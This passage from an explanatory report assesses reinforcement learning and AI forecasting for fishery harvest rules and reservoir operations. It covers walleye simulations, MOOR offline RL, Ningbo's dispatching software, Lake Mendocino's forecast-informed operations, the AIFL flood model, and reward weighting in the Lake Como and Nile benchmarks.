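The government's default method derives all three numbers in the harvest rule from the best constant exploitation rate. When the objective is total catch, the resulting rule closes the fishery below about 0.73 kilograms per hectare and reaches its top rate of 13 percent at 1.45. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also used a search program to set the three numbers without that constraint. The tuned rule closes the fishery only below 0.42 kilograms per hectare and reaches its top rate of 63 percent at 2.13.

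They scored the rules on total catch, on steady catch and on trophy fish. For steady catch, they raised each year's catch to the power of 0.6 before adding up the years. Four years with a catch of 1 then score 4, while one year with a catch of 4 and three with nothing score about 2.3. The table gives the average scores over 500 runs, which are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
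|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned three-number rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Canada's default | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Best constant exploitation rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Network with biomass only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network with biomass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Neither network beat the tuned rule on total catch. Individual runs varied by about 25 points, largely because some simulated millennia produced more young fish than others, but averages over 500 runs are accurate to about one point. The 3-point gap between the tuned rule and the better network could therefore be chance, but the default's 24-point shortfall is too large to be. That shortfall doesn't make the default a bad rule, because the score counted only fish caught, not fish left in the lake. The default gives up some catch for safety by never allowing a higher exploitation rate than the constant rule and by stopping fishing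 when the stock is low.

Rules with almost the same total catch produced very different fishing patterns, from a nearly constant rate to bursts separated by quiet years. Managers who mainly want a large catch can therefore choose a rule for its simplicity or steadiness and lose very little catch. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's project briefing *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings* reports that RL was "unable to outperform classic solutions" for yield or consistency, so a network has no advantage on those goals to offset being harder to understand.

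In the steady-catch column, the network with more information scored 11 points lower than the network with less, although it could have matched the other's score by ignoring average weight. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues attribute the loss to survey noise combined with the network's heavy reliance on weight, and suggest that a moving average, a larger network and longer training could help. Without the other rules for comparison, nobody would have noticed the problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that RL can settle on an inferior rule and give no sign of it. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally matched or beat RL on problems small enough for them to solve.

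### Bursts of fishing for trophy fish

Under the trophy objective, which counts only fish older than ten, the network that received average weight scored almost a third more than the next best rule. After a big breeding year, the average weight in the survey falls and the network closes the fishery while the young fish grow. Roughly 8 to 15 years after they hatched, it harvests them in a short burst at an exploitation rate near 75 percent, followed by smaller bursts and further closures.

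Fisheries scientists call this pulse fishing. In 1969 Carl Walters, a member of the team, used an ordinary computer simulation to show that it can be the best strategy when boats cannot avoid catching fish of all ages. The network found the same strategy without being given it, which is encouraging evidence that the training works. But Walters's earlier result shows that analysts did not need RL to find it.

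No hand-written rule in the comparison used average weight, just as none used information about the predator in the three-species ecosystems. Scientists have no standard form for a rule based on both biomass and average weight, but they could try one that closes a lake when average weight drops below a set figure and allows heavy fishing once it recovers. The tuned three-number rule scored 89, less than the 96 of a constant rate, even though it can imitate a constant rate almost perfectly, so the search program evidently missed better settings. A more thorough search would have narrowed the network's lead but probably not closed it, since biomass alone doesn't show whether the fish are old.

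Trophy fishing is still the best case for RL in either study. The objective is unusual, the useful information has more than one dimension, and there was no established rule to copy. A network can save analysts a long search for one under those conditions, and the gain was large enough to justify some effort to understand how the network works.

Anglers may not want this result. Big breeding years occur about once every 40 years on average, and someone who wins a licence in a lottery presumably hopes to catch a fish that summer. The trophy score is the same whether the large fish come evenly over the years or all in one season. Management strategy evaluation (MSE) normally involves fishers and other interested groups in setting the objectives, but Montealegre-Mora and colleagues considered that outside the scope of their study. Scoring both trophy fish and steady catches would probably have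 produced a gentler rule, and the anglers would have had to say how much of each they wanted.

The simulation also makes the bursts look safer than they would be in a lake. Survey errors affected which exploitation rate the network chose, but the simulated fleet then removed exactly that share of the fish it could catch. A real manager would have to set a TAC by multiplying the rate by an uncertain biomass estimate. If the estimate is 10 percent too high, a planned rate of 75 percent removes 82.5 percent of the fish and leaves 17.5 percent instead of 25, which means 30 percent fewer survivors. At a planned rate of 13 percent, the same error leaves 85.7 percent instead of 87, which means only 1.5 percent fewer survivors.

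Survey errors in the simulation were also independent from year to year, so an overestimate one year did not make another more likely the next. Real assessments can overestimate a stock for years in a row, as they did with northern cod. Because the simulated errors tended to cancel out over time, the network was not trained to handle errors that accumulate.

### Learning from past catches

Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records, so the program does not have to try out actions. In 2021, *MOOR*, by Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, proposed it for fisheries, where experiments on a real stock are slow and risky.

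Their program, MOOR, starts with a yearly record of catches and fishing effort, such as the number of days boats spent at sea. It fits a growth model with four unknowns: how fast a small stock grows, the carrying capacity, the initial stock size, and the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Planning software then looks for the effort that gives the largest discounted catch under the fitted model. Because nobody observes the stock size directly, the software keeps a probability for each possible size and updates them after every year's catch.

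In the first tests, on simulated stocks without random variation, small errors did little harm. For one stock, MOOR's estimates of three of the four unknowns were off by about 10 percent, but its plan achieved only about 3.5 percent less than a plan based on the true values. The errors partly cancelled out because a slightly larger stock and slightly less efficient boats produce the same catches.

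A follow-up by Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, *Model-based offline reinforcement learning for sustainable fishery management*, made the task harder by adding random variation in growth, deleting 10 of the 50 years of data and, in some tests, fitting the wrong type of growth curve. MOOR's plans still generally achieved at least 85 percent of the best possible result. Ju and colleagues ran each plan on the true simulated stock rather than on the model MOOR had fitted, so they measured how a rule performs when the model behind it is wrong. The retraining test on the three-species ecosystem did not measure this.

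MOOR did this well only because the historical record was unusually informative. Fishing effort rose from a level that removed 5 percent of the stock a year to one that removed about 90 percent. This fishing nearly wiped out the slowest-growing stock, which collapsed after roughly 30 of the 50 years, and MOOR learned from that data how a small stock behaves.

Ju and colleagues then tried records in which the fleet took around 5 percent of the stock every year. Models that fitted the same record almost equally well now produced very different plans. In one case, the fitted model predicted the largest lasting catch at an effort of 80 units, which removes 40 percent of the stock a year. The true stock could grow by at most 30 percent a year, so that effort wiped it out. According to the growth equation, the best constant effort for that stock was about 28 units.

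A lightly fished stock stays large. With 5 percent removed each year, the slow-growing stock would settle at around 80 percent of its carrying capacity, and its record would contain little evidence of how it grows when it is small. Another fifty years of the same fishing would add hardly any. A fishery with steady, moderate catches is often well managed, but its record would be among the least useful for offline learning. Managers could vary the catch on purpose to learn more, but they would again be experimenting on a real stock.

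A program can at least detect the problem. MOOR already fits its model many times from different starting points and keeps the version with the smallest error. A developer could also keep the versions that fit almost as well and compare the resulting plans. If one plan sets effort at 28 and another at 80, the record is not enough to tell which is better, and managers should stay close to the effort levels they have already tried.

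### From the simulator to the sea

In 2024, Kühn and colleagues found no fishery using a quota rule learned by RL, although the management studies they list go back to 1999. No fishery appears to have adopted one since. MOOR's published tests used only synthetic data. According to the walleye study, managers in Alberta set catches using indicators from autumn net surveys.

Rawat describes RL researchers as having "simulator omnipotence", because they own the process that generates their data and can produce millions of trials at almost no cost. The walleye networks trained on six million simulated years, whereas the catch record that Schijns and colleagues used for northern cod, which is exceptionally long, covers 512 years. Computing power can add simulated years almost without limit, but only real observations can show whether the simulated fish behave like wild ones.

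Existing procedures could still accommodate a learned rule, since MSE can test a network as easily as a formula. The southern bluefin tuna countries could include a network among the candidates for their next procedure and test it against the same pessimistic scenarios as the others. For a fair test, the scientists would need to keep some of those scenarios out of the network's training. Otherwise the network would be tested on scenarios it had already trained on, an advantage the hand-written rules would not have.

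A harder problem is checking the quotas after adoption. Anyone can recalculate the tuna formula and see that catch rates accounted for nearly all of the increase it produced in 2025, so people could question whether those rates were reliable. A network with thousands of parameters does not provide such a breakdown.

The walleye network for trophy fish is fairly easy to inspect, however, because it has only two inputs, biomass and average weight, and one chart can show its entire behaviour. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues' chart shows that at high biomass the network reduces fishing as the stock grows, which they call highly non-intuitive. This may be a sensible way to protect a large young generation, or it may be an artefact of training in which such conditions were rare. Managers could ask for an explanation of that part of the rule before adopting it, or overwrite that part by hand. With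 ten inputs, no single chart could show the whole rule, and such an oddity would be much easier to miss.

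## Ningbo and Lake Mendocino: forecasts that advise dam operators

No fishery appears to set its quota with a learned rule, but some dam operators already take advice from forecasting software as a storm approaches. The software used in Ningbo, a port city on China's typhoon-prone coast, includes an AI model. At Lake Mendocino in northern California, the forecasts come mainly from conventional weather models, and engineers spent about a decade testing how far to rely on them. In both places, people still decide when to open the gates.

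### Releasing too early or too late

A reservoir that both prevents floods and supplies water should be partly empty when a storm arrives and full when the dry season starts. Operators who release water before a storm lose part of the year's supply if the storm misses, but if they wait, they may have to open the gates at the height of the storm, when the river downstream is already high.

Lake Mendocino lost water in this way in December 2012. According to the science magazine Eos, heavy rain raised the lake high enough to require a release. The storms that would normally have refilled it never came, and California was entering a drought that lasted several years.

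The opposite mistake can flood towns. In August 2020, torrential rain fell on South Korea's Seomjin River when the reservoir behind its main dam was already fairly full. The state water company, K-water, had to release a lot of water quickly, which flooded the town of Gurye and other places downstream. Residents blamed K-water for not making room earlier, much as people flooded below Australia's Wivenhoe Dam in 2011 sued its operators. K-water replied that far more rain had fallen than the weather agency forecast. A government-commissioned inquiry found several causes, including the reservoir's high starting level, the dam's small flood storage and weaknesses in the river's defences. Human judgement therefore failed at Seomjin, but software using the same rainfall forecast could have made the same mistake.

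A simple calculation shows when an early release is worthwhile. Suppose an unnecessary release costs $C$ in lost water, a flood that the release would have prevented costs $L$, and the storm has a probability $p$ of arriving. If the storm comes, it refills the lake, so the expected cost of releasing is $(1-p)C$. The expected cost of waiting is $pL$. Releasing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

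If the flood would do nine times as much harm as losing the water, the operator should release water whenever the chance of the storm is above 10 percent. Near that threshold, about nine releases in ten will turn out to be unnecessary, so a good operator can look wasteful for years. The threshold also depends on how the city weighs flooding against water shortages, which no weather forecast can determine.

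### Rule curves

The operators at Lake Mendocino had no such choice in 2012 because they were following a rule curve (or guide curve), the schedule of seasonal storage limits in the Army Corps of Engineers' manual for the dam.

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres when full, and its rule curve allows 70 million in December. A storm raises the lake to 82 million. The operators must release 12 million as soon as the river below can safely carry it, even if the forecast shows three dry weeks.

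*Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) at UC San Diego, explains why rule curves don't use forecasts. American dam building peaked in the 1960s, when nobody could reliably predict rainfall and runoff, so engineers based the rules on historical records and cautious flood management. Many dams still use those rules. Rule curves have the advantages that anyone can check whether operators followed them and that a bad forecast cannot mislead the operators. The disadvantage is that operators release water before dry weeks that forecasters could have predicted.

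### Ningbo's dispatching software

Ningbo has much less water per person than the Chinese average and lies in the path of typhoons, so releasing too much water from its reservoirs risks a shortage and holding too much risks a flood. Wu (2026), in *How Can Flood Control and Water Storage Be Balanced?*, a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, describes dispatching software built around an AI forecasting model. Calculating one complete plan for the Yong River basin used to take 5 to 10 minutes, and the AI model does it in 5 to 10 seconds. Wu presents the model's advantage as speed rather than accuracy.

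Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) adds that the recommendations refresh every five minutes. Each one covers how much water to release, how much to store later and how much room will remain when the flood peak arrives. The platform also handles linked reservoirs together. Zhougongzhai lies upstream of Jiaokou, one of the city's main water sources, so water released from Zhougongzhai takes up room in Jiaokou.

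Wu counts 16 reservoirs on the shared platform. In October, Ifeng's *From "Judging by Experience" to "Driven by Data"* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, described a system that covers all 34 of the city's large and medium reservoirs. The system's flood-forecasting model uses hourly rainfall forecasts for the land that drains into each reservoir, but the article does not call that model AI, so the AI model may serve only some of the 34.

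Dispatchers used to wait for a general weather forecast, read off the expected rain and choose a typical storm pattern by hand. Now the system imports a 72-hour rainfall forecast and generates several release plans. It sends alerts when expected rain passes 50, 100 and 250 millimetres. When it predicts more than 100 millimetres over a reservoir in the next 24 hours, it suggests an early release. One dispatcher told Ifeng that the job had changed from making an agonising decision to comparing plans.

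Typhoon Dolphin tested the arrangement in August 2026. It brought 379 millimetres of rain across the city, a record for a typhoon there, according to Ifeng's *Record Rain from Typhoon Dolphin* (2026), which reprints text from the water authority. Several reservoirs had released water early, after a forecast issued almost a day ahead. *Dolphin Brings Ample Rain* (Bian, 2026) reports that by the following evening the 34 reservoirs held 934 million cubic metres, or 84 percent of the permitted amount, which eased an earlier shortage. Ten of the city's 18 main municipal rivers had risen above their warning levels, and three had passed the higher level their defences are meant to withstand.

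When Typhoon Champi came in October, the reservoirs had plenty of room, so dispatchers aimed to keep as much of the rain as they safely could. Storage rose by nearly 40 million cubic metres.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the software helped. The accounts come from Chinese media, and some republish the water authority's own text. None gives error rates for the forecasts or compares the recommended releases with what dispatchers would otherwise have done. Tide News's *Zhejiang Issues This Year's Second Commander's Order* (2026) also reports that the province had ordered reservoirs to release water before Dolphin made landfall. Ningbo's dispatchers would therefore have had to make room for the storm even without AI.

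### Who gives the order

The software in Ningbo works at level 2. It recommends an action, and people issue the release orders. Wu describes a chain that links the city, its counties and the managers of each reservoir. According to the October article, the work, from spotting a risk to sending the order, takes place in the city's reservoir management centre. None of the accounts names the official who signs the orders.

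The draft *Detailed Rules for the Emergency Dispatch of Water Projects in Wenzhou*, another city in Zhejiang, assign city and county water bureaus to direct releases and each reservoir's managers to carry out their orders. The rules cite provincial regulations that also cover Ningbo, so its chain of command is probably similar.

The province can intervene over the city's head. Ji (2026) spent the night of an earlier typhoon in Zhejiang's flood headquarters and describes in *Solid Preparation, Scientific Dispatch* how weather, water and emergency officials conferred before sending instructions. A software recommendation is one contribution to such a meeting, but if a water release goes wrong, an investigator would need to know which recommendation the software displayed, who saw it and who approved the order.

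### What happens to the time for review

Calculating a release plan faster saves little time overall. If operators can lower a lake by 100 cubic metres a second without flooding anyone, they need about 28 hours to make room for 10 million cubic metres, so getting the plan ten minutes sooner makes little difference.

The extra speed is useful mainly for comparing possibilities. The old model could calculate 6 to 12 complete plans in an hour, and the new one can calculate 360 to 720. Dispatchers can therefore see what happens if the typhoon turns north, stalls over the hills or arrives with the high tide, and look for a release that works tolerably in all of those cases. If the fast model is accurate enough, this is better than one careful calculation based on a single forecast.

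Constant updates could also make the review worse. Twelve recommendations arrive every hour, so a dispatcher checking each one for all 16 reservoirs would have less than 19 seconds per reservoir. Busy people tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit called automation bias. If dispatchers approve whichever plan is at the top of the list, the software is in practice setting a default (level 3), although the rules still describe it as advice.

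People in Ningbo appear to work more slowly than the software. Ifeng's *Tempered by Wind and Rain* (2026) reports that staff at Zhougongzhai reassessed the situation every hour during Dolphin. An hourly review gives them time to ask why the recommendation has changed. The software could help by highlighting large changes and their causes, such as a new rainfall forecast, and leaving small ones for the next review. It would still need to alert staff immediately if a lake began rising much faster than expected.

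The same article shows why someone should check the data as well as the plan. On the morning Dolphin arrived, a flow sensor broke at one river station, and a crew took 30 minutes to restore it. The model could have produced six new recommendations in that time, and if it relied on that sensor, all six would have used missing or outdated data. Automatic readings elsewhere were sometimes distorted, so crews waded through floodwater at night to measure the flow by hand.

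Some delays also come from the time people need to respond, rather than from computing. Ifeng's *The Typhoon Has Gone, but the Reservoirs Are Releasing Water* (2026) carries a warning from the water authority that a release can quickly and sharply raise the river below and sweep people off the banks. Residents of low ground have to prepare to leave, and anglers and children have to get away from the water. The people organising this could not follow a release plan that changed every five minutes.

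Zhejiang's order before Dolphin told reservoir managers to act "early, fast and small", which is sensible when forecasts keep changing. Operators who release 100 cubic metres a second can stop after six hours if the typhoon turns away, having lost about 2 million cubic metres instead of the full 10 million. Frequent forecasts help operators decide when to stop the release, and people downstream need only one warning, at the start.

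### How Lake Mendocino earned a more flexible rule

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls Lake Mendocino's flood space, responded to the 2012 loss by asking whether forecasts could safely guide releases. It worked with California agencies and UC San Diego to develop an approach called forecast-informed reservoir operations. Operators may keep some water above the old limit while the forecast is dry, but must release it before a large storm.

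In the earlier example, a forecast-informed rule might allow 80 million cubic metres in December instead of 70 million. Operators who found 82 million in the lake would release only 2 million. They could keep the other 10 million only as long as they were confident of getting rid of it in time. The extra volume $V$ that they can safely hold is at most

$$V = qT,$$

where $q$ is how fast they can lower the lake without causing a flood and $T$ is how far ahead they can rely on the forecast. At 100 cubic metres a second, the extra 10 million needs about 28 hours of reliable warning. If the forecast misses the storm, the lake has less room than it would have had under the old curve. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, warn for this reason that forecast errors can leave operators worse off than using no forecast at all.

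The partners began studying the idea in 2014. They started with virtual trials, applying different release rules to past storms using the forecasts available at the time. The Corps then approved temporary departures from its manual, and the lake's operators first used the method on real releases in 2017. CW3E describes the same sequence for other dams, where a temporary departure typically lasts one to five years before anyone considers a permanent change.

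UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir* reports on two winters. The 2019 water year was fairly wet, and 2020 was the third driest in 127 years. Storage increased in both while operators managed the flood risk. In 2020 the gain was 19 percent, or more than 11,000 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres). Because the old rule was fixed, analysts could calculate what it would have required and compare that with what the operators did. Ningbo has no such baseline because its dispatchers previously relied on experience. Two winters cannot show how the method would perform in a once-in-a-century flood.

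In October 2025 the partners signed a revised manual, which changed the lake's flood-control schedule for the first time in the dam's 66-year history. The manual allows the Corps to store up to 11,650 extra acre-feet of water (about 14.4 million cubic metres) when forecasts and decision tools indicate that this is safe, but the Corps can still decline to do so. Sonoma Water, a local agency, decides on releases only when the lake is within its normal supply range.

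The cap limits the damage a bad forecast can do, because operators may not fill the rest of the flood space even if perfect weather is forecast. If the Corps had stored the full extra amount and then received three days' warning of a storm, it would have to release about 55 cubic metres a second more than flowed in to get back to the old limit. Operators can check before the wet season whether the river could carry that much.

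UC San Diego puts the total saving at nearly 30,000 acre-feet over three years. A September 2026 study by Tom Corringham and Denali Pinto estimated that using the approach across California could provide extra water worth $100 million to $200 million a year, Environmental News Network reported. Corringham calls this conservative because it leaves out benefits such as hydropower and recreation. However, the measured savings at Lake Mendocino are stronger evidence, because the estimate is a projection and both researchers belong to the centre that helps lead the programme.

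### Forecasts that do not travel well

Lake Mendocino's record provides little evidence about machine learning, though advocates of AI sometimes find it an attractive example. The forecasts depend mainly on weather models that calculate how air and moisture move. UC San Diego credits their improvement to aircraft that fly into Pacific storms, drifting buoys, observations on land and models designed for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring California much of its rain. People wrote the release rule, tested it and set its limits, rather than having a program learn it by trial and error.

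Using forecasts successfully at one dam does not guarantee success at another. Wilson and colleagues note that rainfall forecasts are better for atmospheric rivers in California than for thunderstorms in the Midwest, where a small error in a storm's predicted location can put the heaviest rain over the wrong valley. They suggest testing release strategies against many possible storms and choosing one that performs acceptably across them, rather than the one that is best for a single forecast.

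Even when the rain forecast is perfect, inflow to a reservoir is uncertain because it depends on how wet the soil is. If 100 millimetres of rain fall on 500 square kilometres, that is 50 million cubic metres of water. Dry soil might let 30 percent of it, or 15 million cubic metres, run into the reservoir, while wet soil might let through 60 percent, or 30 million. According to Eos, Eric Shearer of the Corps and Christine Albano of the Desert Research Institute compared the share of water that reaches the reservoir at 42 sites in the western United States. It varied less at some small, low basins in southern California than higher in the Sierra Nevada, though it was also fairly steady at the highest elevations, where most precipitation falls as snow. They also measured how long the water took to reach each reservoir, because a two-day delay gives operators two more days to decide.

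The Corps planned to screen 419 dams for the method within five years of that work. The screening considers the quality of local weather forecasts but cannot readily assess runoff forecasts, because those are too specific to each river. A dam could therefore appear suitable in the screening even if its river's runoff is hard to predict.

### AI river forecasts in rare floods

Machine learning is well suited to predicting river flow from rainfall. *AIFL* (Artificial Intelligence for Floods), a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicts daily river flow up to ten days ahead. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) trained its neural network on data from 18,588 river basins around the world. The network learned how rainfall, temperature and other weather, together with basin features such as soil and slope, relate to the flow that gauges recorded.

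Most of the training used reconstructions of past weather from 1980 to 2019, which are based on observations. A working system has to use forecasts, which contain errors that the reconstructions do not. To reduce this distribution shift, Taccari and colleagues trained the network further on real forecasts from 2016 to 2019. This two-stage training worked better than training on forecasts alone or mixing the two kinds of data from the start.

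They tested the result at 2,003 gauges between 2021 and 2024. One of their measures, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the river's average flow:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar{Q})^2}.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ is the predicted flow and $\bar{Q}$ is the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1. The median gauge scored 0.53, which means the model's total squared error there was a little under half of the error from predicting the average flow every day.

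That is a useful result for a global model, but an operator mostly cares about the few days when the dam is in danger. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), an article by members of the team, reports no false alarms for floods up to the size expected once in 50 years, but the model missed some floods, especially the rarest. It correctly estimated total flow at the median gauge, so it probably underestimated the peaks of at least some large floods while its errors on ordinary days cancelled out.

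A dam operator would usually want the opposite pattern. If a flood costs nine times as much as the water lost in a needless release, it is worth accepting many false alarms to catch one more flood. The operator could partly correct the model by acting at a lower predicted flow, for example when it predicts a 5-year flood instead of a 20-year one. A bigger limitation is that AIFL gives one predicted flow for each day, with no range or probability, so it does not supply the $p$ the operator's calculation needs. Running it on many alternative weather forecasts would give a range, but that range would not account for the model's own errors.

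Rare floods are difficult to predict for any model that learns from records. Forty years of data for a river have only about a 55 percent chance of including a 50-year flood. Training on thousands of rivers helps because the model can learn from floods elsewhere, but data from a flood on a steep Norwegian river may be of little help in predicting one on a flat Chinese river. The second stage of AIFL's training covered only four years, during which a given river had about an 8 percent chance of a 50-year flood.

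AIFL has had some success with moderately rare events. When Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024, the model predicted a clear flood on one small river up to six days before the peak, which was about a 1-in-20-year event. However, Google's global flood model did better than AIFL at 57 percent of the gauges the team compared.

Local models can also predict one feature of a flood more accurately than another. In *A Comparison of Machine-Learning and Physical Models for Real-Time Flood Forecasting in the Changzhao Reservoir Basin*, Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network with a standard Chinese hydrological model at a reservoir in Zhejiang. The network estimated the size of the flood peak more accurately on average, but the standard model better predicted its timing. Timing matters a great deal in a city like Ningbo, where operators try to keep released water from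 reaching the centre at the same time as high tide and floodwater from other rivers. An operator who chose the network only for its smaller errors in peak size might release water at the wrong time.

Before an extreme storm occurs, developers can test a model by removing the largest floods from its training records, training it on the rest and measuring how far it underestimates the floods they removed. Typhoon Dolphin offers Ningbo a harder test, because it brought more rain than any earlier typhoon in the city's records. For each dam, the city could compare the inflows its model predicted one, six and 24 hours ahead with the actual inflows, including the timing of each peak.

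## Learned reservoir rules and the weighing of competing uses

Software only advises the dam operators in Ningbo and at Lake Mendocino, but researchers have also trained programs to choose how much water to release. A program can learn this by copying operators' past decisions, which preserves their habits, good and bad. It can also search for the releases that score highest in a simulator, but someone must first decide how much a flooded street counts against a dry field in that score.

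### Copying the operators

Yu, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *PLSTM-Reg v1.0*, trained a neural network on daily records from 256 major American reservoirs. It received the weather, the inflow, the water in storage and fixed facts such as each dam's height and main purpose, and learned to predict how much the operators released. Yu and colleagues trained it on the years 1990 to 2004 and tested it on records from 2010 onwards. Their main measure was the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

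$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(\rho-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and actual releases, $\alpha$ compares how much they vary, and $\beta$ compares their averages. A perfect prediction scores 1. For the next day's release, the median reservoir scored 0.96, against 0.83 for networks each trained on a single reservoir. In long simulations of reservoirs the network had not trained on, the median was 0.73. The best of three standard formulas, with default settings, scored 0.55.

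The network suits its purpose of representing dams in large-scale river models. Its scores would be a poor reason to let it run a dam, because they measure only how closely it matches the operators' decisions. A network that perfectly copied the operators at Lake Mendocino would have released water just before the drought, as they did in 2012. A network trained before a dam's manual changed would also keep following the old manual.

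*Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research*, a 2024 survey, slightly overstates the limits of imitation when it says that the expert's ability bounds the imitator's performance, and that a short-sighted expert can therefore produce a short-sighted program. A network that learns from many operators may average out their random slips and be steadier than any one of them, but it will keep their habitual mistakes.

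Copying operators' past decisions has an advantage over searching for a high score. Operators sometimes meet obligations that nobody has written down as a number, such as holding a river steady while fish spawn. If they do so every year, the habit is in the record and a network may learn it, but a program that only searches for a high score will not.

### Scoring releases from Lake Como

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of practice problems for reinforcement learning (RL), one of which is a dam modelled on Lake Como in northern Italy. Each day the program receives the lake's level, an average of recent water demand and the time of year, then chooses how much water to release, in cubic metres per second. The simulator works out the new level hour by hour and overrides any release that the dam could not physically make or that breaks its operating limits.

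The reward consists of five penalties, each multiplied by a weight that the user sets.

| Penalty | Size on each day, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Shortage | Demand minus whatever the dam releases beyond the river's minimum flow |
| Overflow | 1 if the lake is above its upper limit, otherwise 0 |
| Starvation | 1 if the lake is below its lower limit, otherwise 0 |
| Wasted water | Any release above demand |
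| Infeasible release | The square of the gap between the chosen release and the actual one |

If every weight were 1, a day of flooding would count no more than a shortage of one cubic metre per second, so the user has to choose weights that make the terms comparable. The overflow penalty is also the same whether the lake is one centimetre or one metre over the limit. A rule that accepts a few deep floods to avoid many shallow ones would therefore score well, though people on the shore might prefer the opposite.

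The terms for shortage and waste conflict. Suppose demand is 100 cubic metres per second and the river's minimum flow is 5. The dam must release 105 to satisfy both, and the formula then counts 5 as waste. If it releases only 100, there is no waste but there is a shortage of 5. A user who weights waste more heavily than shortage has therefore instructed the program to leave people slightly short every day, probably without meaning to.

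Salaorni and colleagues trained a small network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, on 52 years of records and tested it on the following 13. It scored higher than four simple rules and was much better at avoiding overflows. One rule chose releases at random, one always chose the middle of the range, one always chose the maximum, and one followed recent demand. But none of them took account of the lake's level, which even the crudest rule curve does, so the comparison is a weak test.

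The operators' own releases would make a better benchmark. Salaorni and colleagues note that researchers can reconstruct these releases from the lake levels and train a model to imitate them, but they did not compare the operators' score with the network's. Such a comparison would also need care, because the operators were not trying to maximise the formula used for scoring.

### How the weights decide who goes short

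The Lake Como task has a single figure for demand, so it doesn't address how to divide the water among users. Most reservoirs serve several users. Suppose one has 90 million cubic metres left for the dry season. A town wants 40 million and the farms want 80 million, so they will be 30 million short in total. The program minimises a weighted sum of the two shortages.

If the penalty rises in proportion to the shortage, the user with the larger weight gets everything it wants and the other absorbs the whole loss. Squaring the shortages makes large ones disproportionately costly, so the program shares the loss. With weights $w_T$ for the town and $w_F$ for the farms, the town's shortage is then

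$$s_T = 30 \times \frac{w_F}{w_T + w_F}.$$

| What the reward penalises | Town gets (wants 40) | Farms get (want 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage, town's weight 1 percent higher | 40 | 50 |
| Shortage, farms' weight 1 percent higher | 10 | 80 |
| Squared shortage, equal weights | 25 | 65 |
| Squared shortage, town's weight doubled | 30 | 60 |
| Squared percentage shortage, equal weights | 34 | 56 |

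The algorithm, the reservoir and the weather are the same in every row. A tiny change in the weights between the first two rows moves 30 million cubic metres of water from the town to the farms. Equal weights are no more neutral, because the split depends on how the program measures shortages. If it measures them in cubic metres, the town loses 37.5 percent of the water it wants and the farms lose about 19 percent. If it measures them as percentages, the town loses 15 percent and the farms lose 30 percent.

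Designers make similar choices about floods. *MARLIN* (2025), a learning system for networks of reservoirs, gives each reservoir its own flood weight to reflect the priority of populated areas. A planner could defend giving a city more weight than a village, but the villagers would struggle to object if the weight appeared only in the program's settings.

### Learning a set of rules

Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores each rule separately on each objective. The program discards a rule only if another rule dominates it, meaning the other rule is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining rules form the Pareto set.

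In the example, a rule that gives the town 25 and the farms 65 dominates one that gives the town 20 and the farms 60, because both users get more. It does not dominate a rule that gives the town 30 and the farms 60, because the town prefers that one. The program returns the 25/65 and 30/60 rules, and people choose between them.

Trying many different weights and collecting the winners can miss some undominated rules. Suppose three rules score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. None dominates another, but whatever the weights, one of the extreme rules has a weighted average of at least 5, which beats the compromise's 4. Negotiators who saw only the winners would not know about the compromise. Alternating between the extreme rules each year would average 5 on each objective, but a farm that gets no water every second year may go out of business.

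### The Nile benchmark

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a simulation of the Nile. Ethiopia has built the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam upstream of Sudan and Egypt, and the three countries have not agreed on how to share the river. In the simulation, the program sets monthly releases over 20 years from that dam, from Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and from Egypt's High Aswan Dam. Its only inputs are the month and how full each reservoir is. The four objectives are to limit irrigation shortages in Egypt, limit irrigation shortages in Sudan, keep the water at Aswan high enough to generate power, and produce hydropower for Ethiopia.

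Researchers compared three learning algorithms, GPI-LS, PCN and CapQL, with evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS), which water engineers have used for about a decade. EMODPS is also an automated search. It starts with a population of random rules, simulates each one, keeps those with the best trade-offs and alters them to make the next generation. The resulting rules are not easy to read either. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) points out that their parameters have no physical meaning.

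The main measure was hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area containing every pair of scores that is no worse than a chosen worst point and that at least one rule in the set can match or beat. With four objectives, it is a four-dimensional volume. *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, repeated the Nile test with 48 hours of training for every method and added a six-objective test on the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States. The table gives each hypervolume as a percentage of EMODPS's.

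| Algorithm | Nile, 2025 | Nile, 2026 | Susquehanna, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 68 | 90 | 18 |
| PCN | 10 | 28 | 0.2 |
| CapQL | 1 | 20 | 3 |

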